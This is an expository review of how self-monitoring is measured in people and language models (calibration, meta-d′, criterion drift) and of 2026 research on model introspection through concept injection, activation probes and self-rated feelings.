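# How self-monitoring fails under stress in people and AI systems

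## Self-monitoring and how it is measured

Self-monitoring is a system's tracking and judging of its own states, answers and errors. A student does it when she doubts an exam answer and goes back to it. In a looser sense, a chatbot does it when it attaches "70% sure" to a reply. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, and researchers have more recently applied the term to large language models, neural networks that learn from text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of that work, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) date the interest from about 2023.

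Self-monitoring is imperfect even under normal conditions, and stress can make it worse in several ways that look alike to an observer. A person who lets too many of their own mistakes through may have become less able to spot them, or may spot them as well as ever but be more willing to let them pass. Distinguishing these cases requires a model of self-monitoring and a few measures that psychologists first developed for experiments on perception.

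### The object level and the meta level

The usual starting point is the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into an object level and a meta level. The object level does the task, such as recalling a date, and the meta level keeps an ongoing model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates that model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Control returns no information about the object level, so it depends on monitoring, but monitoring can occur without control.

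A student preparing for an exam, for example, sets a standard of mastery, judges how well she knows each item, and studies it until her judgment reaches the standard. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right on a later test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The score alone does not show why. People may have misjudged how well they knew the items or stopped at a lower standard than the instructions set.

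A self-report is what a person or model says about its own state, confidence or reasons. Nelson and Narens treat self-reports as data to be explained. They compare this to an optics specialist examining a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts. Self-reports need this scrutiny because people sometimes confabulate, giving an account of their own state or reasons that sounds sincere but isn't based on the actual cause. Even distorted reports matter, because people act on their own judgments whether or not those judgments are right.

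### Forms of self-monitoring in people and in language models

Psychologists have measured confidence more than any other form of self-monitoring. People can make confidence judgments at several stages. Before studying, they can predict which items will be easy to learn. During or after study, they can predict whether they will remember an item they now know, or whether they would recognise one they can't currently recall (the "feeling of knowing"). After answering, they can rate how likely the answer is to be correct. The three predictive judgments correlate only weakly with one another, so Nelson and Narens suggested that each draws on somewhat different aspects of memory. A failure in one kind of judgment is therefore weak evidence of failure in the others.

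People also detect their own errors, as when a typist stops at a wrong letter before anyone points it out, and report their feelings, for instance on anxiety questionnaires. Reports of feelings are harder to check. A researcher can check a confidence rating against the correct answer, but can compare a report of anxiety only with indirect signs such as heart rate or stress hormones, which measure the body's response rather than the feeling itself.

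Language models have rough counterparts to these measures. A model can state its confidence in words or numbers, and researchers can also measure the probability that the network assigned to the words of its answer. The two signals can disagree, and each has drawbacks. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of confidence statements on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. He uses word probabilities instead, but concedes that they partly measure how fluent an answer is.

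A model can also review and revise its own output. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the technical literature uses "metacognition" to mean only this. Lastly, a model can report on its internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting one's own outputs, such as the fifth word of a reply not yet written, from reporting on activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. A model could predict its outputs well without having any access to its activations.

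Researchers disagree about whether a language model has anything like a meta level. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for models, and they report the view that apparent self-assessment only reproduces patterns in the training text. Researchers who measure self-monitoring mostly do not address the question. Cacioli requires only that some internal signal separates correct answers from wrong ones, with or without a distinct second system. Researchers can therefore apply the same measures to people and models, but similar scores would not show that similar mechanisms produced them.

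### Calibration, sensitivity and criterion

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. To measure it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers there. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the formula

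C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − c̄ⱼ)²

where N is the number of answers, Nⱼ the number in group j, fⱼ the confidence stated in that group and c̄ⱼ the share of its answers that are correct. A perfectly calibrated judge scores 0. People typically turn out to be overconfident, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) so do most language models when they have to put their confidence into words.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a system's correct answers from its errors. It can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine a person who states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Anyone who knew this pattern could identify every error, yet the person is extremely overconfident about the wrong answers. Cacioli describes the opposite case,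 a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The criterion is how much evidence a judge needs before saying "error", "good enough" or "sure". Moving it changes how often the judge gives that answer, but not how well the judge can tell one case from another.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, puts numbers on these ideas. Suppose an observer must decide whether a faint striped pattern appeared on the left or the right of a screen. Each stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial. The evidence from left-hand patterns forms one bell curve and the evidence from right-hand patterns another, of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"),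 the measure of sensitivity in the task itself. The criterion c is the point on the scale at which the observer switches from answering "left" to answering "right". Researchers estimate both from counts:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here HR, the hit rate, is the share of right-hand patterns to which the observer answers "right". FAR, the false-alarm rate, is the share of left-hand patterns to which the observer answers "right". The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer with rates of 75% and 25% has a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. An observer with rates of 88% and 43% has the same d′ and a c of about −0.5. The two observers tell the patterns apart equally well, but the second one's negative c indicates a bias toward answering "right".

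Meta-d′ applies this reasoning to confidence. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the pattern of confidence ratings that the real observer gave. Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same unit, one can be divided by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the task signal allows. At 0.7, according to Fleming and Lau, 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person rates their confidence in it. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when the observer receives more evidence between answering and rating. Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio in three 2025 language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508). The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The ratios ranged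 from about 0.65 to 0.90.

The same experimenters also moved the models' criterion on purpose, by describing one of the two answers as risky in the prompt. The models then mostly required more evidence before giving that answer. GPT-5's c went below −0.6 when the warning was on one answer and above 0.6 when it was on the other. Such a shift is a sensible response to an instruction, unlike criterion drift, in which the threshold changes over time without anyone deciding to change it.

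Meta-d′ needs a task with two possible answers, but most questions people ask chatbots are open-ended. Cacioli shows that applying the formula to open-ended answers keeps the M-ratio near 1 whatever the model does, because both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness. He therefore measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct, as a fraction of the total uncertainty. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work suggesting that even in two-choice tasks, the M-ratio varies somewhat with task performance and overall confidence, more than researchers long believed.

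### An example with 200 answers

A hypothetical system gives 200 answers, 150 correct and 50 wrong, and marks each one "sure" or "not sure". At baseline, it marks 120 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones "sure". The table compares this baseline with two ways the marking can get worse while the answers stay the same. The last column is z(share of correct answers marked "sure") minus z(share of wrong answers marked "sure").

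| Condition | Sure, when correct | Sure, when wrong | Sure overall | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 of 150 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 70% | 1.09 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 108 of 150 (72%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 70% | 0.22 |
| Criterion drift | 138 of 150 (92%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 84.5% | 1.10 |

At baseline, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, a difference of 1.09. After the loss of sensitivity, the values are 0.58 and 0.36, and the difference falls to 0.22. After criterion drift, the values are 1.41 and 0.31, and the difference is about 1.10, nearly the same as at baseline.

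Counting missed errors barely distinguishes the two failures, because the system is wrongly sure of 31 answers after criterion drift and 32 after the loss of sensitivity. Average confidence is also misleading, because it stays at 70% when sensitivity collapses and rises when only the criterion has moved. The difference shows up in the answers marked "not sure". At baseline, half of them are wrong. After criterion drift there are only 31 such answers, and 19 are wrong, so the mark still helps identify errors. After the loss of sensitivity there are 60, and 18 are wrong. That is 30%, compared with 25% of all answers, so checking these first would be barely better than checking at random. A stricter standard for being sure would return the drifted system to its baseline, but in a system that has lost its sensitivity it would mostly send more correct answers back for checking.

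The difference in z, a simplification of meta-d′, assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau explain that these curves cannot have equal width if the equal-width assumption holds for the task itself, so a change in overall confidence can affect the result. Meta-d′ avoids this problem by using performance on the task to work out what the curves should look like.

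Fleming and Lau note that meta-d′ cannot distinguish noise in the evidence from a criterion that shifts from trial to trial, because both lower the score. This matters for studies of drift, as the example shows on a small scale. If a researcher analyses the whole session at once, pooling the baseline answers with the drifted ones, the system is sure of 258 of 300 correct answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. The difference in z is then 1.06, lower than in either half, although the system could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones equally well throughout. A larger shift in the criterion would lower the pooled score further. To detect drift, researchers have to measure early and late answers separately.

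### Stressors and failures

Load is the demand that a task places on limited resources. In people, that resource is often working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. In a language model, it is the context, the text that the model can take into account at once. Experimenters raise load in people by adding a second task, and in models by lengthening the text or adding instructions.

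Acute stress is a short-lived bodily response to a threat or challenge. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (Reyes, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a hormonal chain that releases cortisol and catecholamines (the family that includes adrenaline), which act on the prefrontal cortex, a region that judgments of confidence also depend on. Researchers often provoke acute stress in the laboratory by having someone give a speech and do mental arithmetic before an unfriendly panel. The everyday word "overwhelmed" covers both load and acute stress, but either can occur alone. An air traffic controller may be calm on a busy shift, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis may be stressed with nothing to do. The distinction matters even more for language models, which can run short of context but have no hormones. Research on stress in models can only examine either their responses to distressing text or the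 activations that correspond to emotion concepts, and neither shows that a model feels anything.

Contradiction is information that conflicts with the system's answer, as when two documents disagree or a user objects that the answer is wrong. Pressure is a demand or incentive to answer in a certain way whether or not the answer is true. It may come from an insistent questioner, a group or, for a language model, training that rewards some replies over others. The two often occur together, but researchers need to distinguish them because a contradiction may contain good evidence, while insistence alone does not. A system that gives up its answer on good evidence is monitoring itself well.

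The failures are distinct from the stressors, and the two may not match one to one. The example showed loss of sensitivity and criterion drift, either of which can occur with poor calibration. When attention narrows, the system takes in fewer cues. It may judge what it still attends to as well as before but fail to notice errors elsewhere, so a test confined to the main task can miss the problem. Sometimes the system notices an error but fails to correct it, which Nelson and Narens's terms would describe as a failure of control with monitoring intact. Confabulation is a failure of self-report. A person may answer well and rate her confidence accurately but still give a false account of why she chose her answer, so scores based only on confidence and correctness can't detect it.

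### Why first-order performance has to be held constant

First-order performance is how well a system does the task itself, apart from how well it judges its own work. Most stressors can lower it, and when it falls, metacognitive sensitivity falls too, even if nothing is wrong with the monitoring. In the extreme case, someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task gets about half the answers right by luck and can't tell which ones, however good her self-monitoring is.

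The same thing happens even when accuracy is well above chance. Suppose an ideal observer uses all the available evidence and is "sure" whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the midpoint between the two curves. With a d′ of 2, this observer gets 84% of the answers right and is sure of 59% of the correct ones and 14% of the wrong ones. If the task gets harder and d′ drops to 1, accuracy falls to 69%, and the observer is sure of 45% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones. The difference in z between these two rates halves, from 1.30 to 0.65, so confidence is much less useful for finding errors. Yet the M-ratio is 1 in both cases, because the observer still uses all the available evidence.

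Researchers can deal with this in the design of the experiment or in the analysis. In their study of stress, Reyes and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the images for each participant until all participants were about equally accurate, and only then compared how well confidence tracked correctness. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, relied on the M-ratio because load lowered both d′ and meta-d′ in their experiments, so the fall in meta-d′ could not by itself show that monitoring had suffered.

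The precaution also changes conclusions about language models. A popular measure of their sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Servajean and Servajean computed both this area and the M-ratio. Across tasks, the area rose and fell with d′ (a correlation of 0.9), while the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did not differ significantly from one task to another. DeepSeek had a larger area when judging sentiment than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral had the larger M-ratio.

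All of this depends on marking the answers correctly. Cacioli had to withdraw a result because his automatic marking overlooked correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the marking, a Mistral model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of the four he tested dropped to third. If a stressor only made a model wordier, this kind of marking would wrongly show a fall in accuracy and a change in self-monitoring.

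## How far people and language models can report their own states

Researchers can check confidence ratings against whether the answers were correct. To check a person's account of why she made a choice, or a model's account of what it was computing when it produced a word, they need independent evidence of the cause or the internal state. Experimenters who study people usually create the cause themselves by changing something in the situation, then ask for an explanation. With language models, they can also change the internal state directly. Researchers using both methods have found false reports from people and models under no particular strain, so a false report under stress is not in itself evidence that stress caused the error.

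### People's accounts of their choices and feelings

The classic source on self-report in people is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite it for the finding that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, interpret it as describing two steps, in which a person first registers that something unusual has happened in her own processing and then makes up the content of the explanation.

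The made-up part of a self-report can still sound sensible. Singh and colleagues describe a philosophical view that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people's. A diner who says she ordered the fish because she wanted something light may be giving the explanation a friend would have guessed. She may be right even if she didn't look inward, so the accuracy of a report is weak evidence of introspection.

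Choice-blindness experiments, such as the one Petter Johansson and Lars Hall published in 2005, can show that a person's stated reason for a choice is false even when the experimenter doesn't know the true one. In such an experiment, a person makes a choice and the experimenter secretly swaps the outcome. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites work of this kind for the finding that people can fail to notice the swap. If someone then defends the option she was given by pointing to a feature that only this option has, the feature can't have caused her choice, because she chose the other one. A missed swap without an explanation is harder to interpret, since a person who cared little about the choice may have forgotten it.

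Judgments about memory raise the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues cite research from 1997 in which people's apparent insight into their own memorising came from shallow cues such as familiarity, not from the memory itself. Such judgments are accurate only when the familiar items are also the well-learned ones.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, point to findings that people's answers about their feelings depend on the wording and context of the question, and that reporting an emotion can change the emotional response. Experimenters also can't put a particular thought into a person's head and then ask about it. As Ferrara notes, they can disturb a person's state only through the stimulus. Language models don't have this limitation, so the most direct tests of introspection now use them.

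### Four criteria for introspection in a model

Chatbots learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not these match what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

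The first criterion is accuracy, and models often fail it. They sometimes claim knowledge they don't have, and Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use for calculations. Suppose a model adds two numbers and, when asked how, says it used the school method of adding the ones, carrying and then adding the tens. If the network computed the sum differently, the explanation is false, even if the sum is correct and the school method works. A model that has learned from arithmetic lessons could give this explanation without any access to its own activations.

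The description must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes and would change if that state changed. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating something from its training.

The third criterion is internality, which means that the causal path from the state to the description must run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that has written three sentences about the sea could infer from them that it was representing the sea, but any reader could make the same inference.

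The fourth, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. The network must register that it is in the state before describing it. Lindsey gives the example of an experimenter who stimulates the neurons that push a model to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become the most likely one. Lindsey concedes that he does not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. Instead, he asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a push toward the word "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer yes.

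### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own activations for every word or part of a word. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. What remains is the concept's vector, v. Concept injection adds this vector to the model's activations h at a chosen layer:

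h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained to the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials but not on others. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued through the reply.

Lindsey injected the concepts for 50 randomly chosen words into nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent and report an injected thought before naming the right concept. A model that named the concept first might have detected it by reading its own output. At the best setting, about two thirds of the way through the layers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20%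 of trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

At low injection strengths, the model usually failed to report anything. Sometimes it denied detecting a concept that was clearly affecting its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and the model wrote about it without treating it as an intrusion, or produced garbled text. Even the successful reports included details that nobody could check, such as Opus 4.1's descriptions of some injected thoughts as intense or out of place. Lindsey suspects that the prompt suggested such details.

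In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect an injected thought, so the 20% success rate did not come from models making such claims indiscriminately. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the correct answer was no. Yes answers did not increase, which suggests that injection had not made the models more inclined to answer yes to anything. He then tested whether the vector created an urge to mention the concept, with a claim of detection being the easiest way to bring it up. When he changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked, Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger to produce any detection, and then did so in 9 of 100 trials.

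These numbers depend on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* resembles choice blindness, in which a person misses an exchange and accepts an outcome she didn't choose. The experimenter showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model, unlike a person who misses the exchange, usually called the word an accident, which was correct. But if the experimenter also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted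 the word as its own, and in the examples it invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on the state of the network before the word appeared.

This effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce it. Reports of different states may therefore depend on different mechanisms, much as people's three predictive judgments of memory draw on different aspects of memory.

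### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey counted detection and naming together, while Lederman and Mahowald counted them separately in two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. They included only coherent replies. The first two rows of the table give the lowest and highest rates among the layers they tried.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
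| Detects it and names the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Claims an injection when there is none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that are "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Largest gain in detection from a hint | 11.4 points | 7.8 points |
| Largest gain in correct naming from a hint | 17.7 points | 9.3 points |

The wrong guesses are the strongest sign that the models fell back on default words when they had no information about the injected concept. If some of the content had been available, a model with an injected vector for "violin" should at least have guessed something musical. But both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which makes up only 0.003% of the words in a standard frequency count. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

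The hint in the last two rows was the concept word itself, which Lederman and Mahowald placed in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, in place of the original experiment's "Ok". The hint improved naming more than detection in both models. In a further test with Qwen, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, and correct naming fell sharply. They conclude that the models use an internal mechanism to detect that something is unusual, but name the concept correctly only because the vector keeps pushing the output toward that word. On this account, only the model's "yes" in a successful trial is evidence of introspection.

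They compare this pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something has happened comes with an invented account of what it was. The comparison holds in that detecting that something happened and identifying what it was are separate steps. It holds less well for the invented accounts, since people's confabulated reasons tend to be plausible in the situation, whereas "apple" was plausible only as an example of a word.

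### Whether injection merely weakens a no

*Introspection or entropy?*, a replication in 14 open models posted on an online forum, also challenges the evidence from yes answers, because counting answers can hide an injection's effect. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a score. Suppose that yes scores 10 points below no when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 2 points below no when it is asked about injected thoughts. An injection that raises yes by 3 points in both cases will change only the second answer. Lindsey's control question, the one about the Earth, would then look unaffected even though its score for yes rose just as much.

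The replication therefore compared the scores. Averaged over the 14 models, injection moved the detection question toward yes by only 0.013 points more than it moved questions such as the one about the Earth, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Injection seemed to make every confident answer less certain, moving a confident no toward yes and many confident yes answers toward no. Another test compared asking about the injected concept with asking about a different one. No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched.

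The result for mismatched concepts agrees with Lederman and Mahowald, who also found that detection doesn't depend on content. The average of zero is less convincing because it combines large effects in opposite directions. In one small Qwen model, injection favoured the detection question by 4.14 points, and in a larger one it favoured the factual questions by 2.83. In the middle layers of Lederman and Mahowald's two models, injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" on the detection question, even on trials where the model finally answered "no". On ordinary questions where the answer was obviously "no", injection made "yes" less likely. A general pull toward uncertainty doesn't predict this pattern.

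Some of their other controls were less favourable. At many layers, the models claimed that somebody had injected a thought into a different model as often as they claimed this about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers that Lederman and Mahowald trust, these rates stay below the rate at which the model reports its own injected thoughts, so some sensitivity remains. But a good part of the yes answers at other layers, and some at these, reflect a bias that the prompt's wording brings out.

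### Altered activations or an unusual situation

Singh and colleagues accept that a model can tell a normal trial from an injected one, but they dispute that it is reporting on its activations. In the original design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual here" are true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two the model is responding to.

In additional trials, the activations were untouched, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced the original result, often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When the models could also choose a third answer, interference through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injected thought, while Qwen mostly chose no interference. Gemma 3 27B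 also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-answer version.

Singh and colleagues set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't allow, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation of another representation. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule has privileged access and could be highly reliable, but it does not represent the state as a state. More accurate reports from a model would not show whether it meets the second requirement.

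Some earlier evidence fails even the first requirement. In one such experiment, the model had to predict whether its stored knowledge or a contradicting text influenced its activations more strongly, for instance when it had learned that Paris was the capital of France and the text named Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted the category for its stored knowledge correctly in 48% of cases. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial encodings of the two names, such as France and Rome, without any activations from the conflict itself, and it was correct in 57% of cases. The model could also have based its correct predictions on the names, perhaps on how common they are, without monitoring any conflict.

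How much the test with the obsessive prompt proves depends on what a monitor should be able to do. Someone who feels dizzy on a boat may not know whether the cause is the sea or an ear infection, but she is still reporting her own state. Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor might not know where a state came from, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, go further and reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They argue that, under Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal path and doesn't merely translate it into a word. Even the weaker reading matters for the study of self-monitoring under stress, because if a model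 can't tell a disturbance in its own processing from a strange prompt, its report that something is wrong doesn't help anyone locate the problem.

### Mechanisms inside the network

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred a mechanism from the models' answers. In 2026 several groups looked for it inside the network. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two stages. In the layers soon after the injection, components they call "evidence carriers" respond to the disturbance, with different carriers responding to different concepts. Further on, a shared set of "gate" components promotes the default answer, "no". Active evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the behaviour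 Lederman and Mahowald observed.

Macar and colleagues found evidence that a model's ability to detect injected concepts depends on more than a single direction in its activations. They exchanged the part of each concept's vector that lies along the direction that best explains detection. For concepts that the model usually detected, this lowered the detection rate from 66% to 39%. Exchanging the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44%, so both parts matter. They also took pairs of detectable concepts and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If a single direction pushed the model toward answering yes, it could produce detection in at most one of the two cases, but the model reported an injection in both for 23% of pairs.

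The circuit is absent before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, training the model to imitate good answers did not help. The ability to detect injected thoughts appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The subjects of the pairs made little difference. After training with the preferences reversed, the model reported injections more often in trials without one than in trials with one.

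Post-training also seems to suppress the reports. Macar and colleagues hypothesized that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals. At the same injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Under the usual signal detection assumption of equal bell curves, these results are compatible with a change in the criterion alone, meaning that the model became more willing to report an injection but no better at detecting one. The altered model's sensitivity, d′, is z(0.638) − z(0.073), or about 1.8. An observer with the same d′ and a criterion strict enough to give 10.8% hits would raise a false alarm about once in 850 trials, which would appear as zero in most experiments. Preference training, by contrast, must have changed sensitivity, because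 the untrained model could not tell the trials apart at all.

To avoid a yes-or-no question, Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer so that the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Three small models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among positions. When random vectors of equal size were injected instead, accuracy was below chance. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the experimenters first selected the 300 concepts that worked best and tuned the layer and strength for each model.

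Experimenters found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, that affect how the model reports the position of an injection. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position at all, and a later group of one or two heads helps select which position it reports. When the experimenters combined the first group's output from a run with an injection at one position with the second group's output from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the second group's run. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the location.

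Both studies found one component that controls whether the model reports a state and a separate one that supplies the content. This makes it harder to dismiss the reports as a general push toward answering yes. But it does not meet Singh and colleagues' stronger requirement, because a circuit that triggers a report when there is enough evidence could still work like the rule that prints a message above a threshold. Zou and colleagues also point out a weakness in the evidence for the first circuit. Macar and colleagues identified it partly with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of the network and may not compute exactly what the network does.

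### Signals in the activations that the reports leave out

If gates hold back reports, an outside observer should find more in the activations than the model reports. Ferrara tested this in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. He either altered part of the model's computation or left it alone, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the chance that the model's answer leaned more toward yes on an altered run than on an untouched one was 50.07%, where guessing would give 50%. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, told altered from untouched runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the change.

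One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, so its answers alone did not show whether Ferrara had altered its computation. Its confidence in that answer partly did. When an altered run was compared with an unaltered one, confidence was lower in the altered run 65% of the time.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies on the path from the internal state to the words. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason for caution about this claim. They altered the processing of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, a probe found the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of basic training, the model had reached 89.6%. The probe was already right 37.2% of the time in the network with random weights,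 before any training, so a probe can find information that the network is not monitoring.

The same experiment suggests why the results disagree so much. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to a slightly later one, the fully trained base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A null result at one site is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability in general. This applies to Ferrara's null result too, although he varied the site and the type of change in three of his models. The same caution applies to comparisons across training stages. OLMo's base model could locate a disturbance without any post-training, while Macar and colleagues found that a base model of the same family could not tell whether a disturbance had occurred. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two tasks used different injections and required different kinds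 of answer.

### Self-ratings of feelings compared with activations

Unlike reports of artificially injected concepts, a model's ratings of its own mood and satisfaction already have uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the model's reported attitudes to its own circumstances as evidence about its welfare, alongside its behaviour and its internal representations of emotion concepts. Researchers can test whether such ratings reflect anything in the network, and they don't need to inject concepts to do so.

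Martorell and Bianchi ran eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, through 100 ten-turn conversations each with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. In separate runs, they asked how interested, focused or impulsive it was. They kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation history. They also trained a probe for each of the four states on replies the model wrote when told to be, for instance, happy or sad. To check the probes, they used them to push replies toward one pole, such as happy. An independent model identified the happier or more focused reply in 63% to 97% of cases.

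The researchers read each probe twice, first over the model's reply before the rating question and again just before the model gave its number. The first readings had little relation to the ratings. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the first probe readings for the same states fell. Where a rating and a probe agreed significantly from turn to turn, the first reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the second explained 13.6%.

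Asking the models about their feelings changed their state. The probe readings after the question differed by about three standard deviations from those at the start of a normal next reply. Asking how long the previous reply had been changed the readings just as much, so the interruption caused the change, not the talk of feelings. Asking people about an emotion can also change it, but the question acts on a feeling they already have. In these models, the question mostly removed the relation between one turn's reading and the next.

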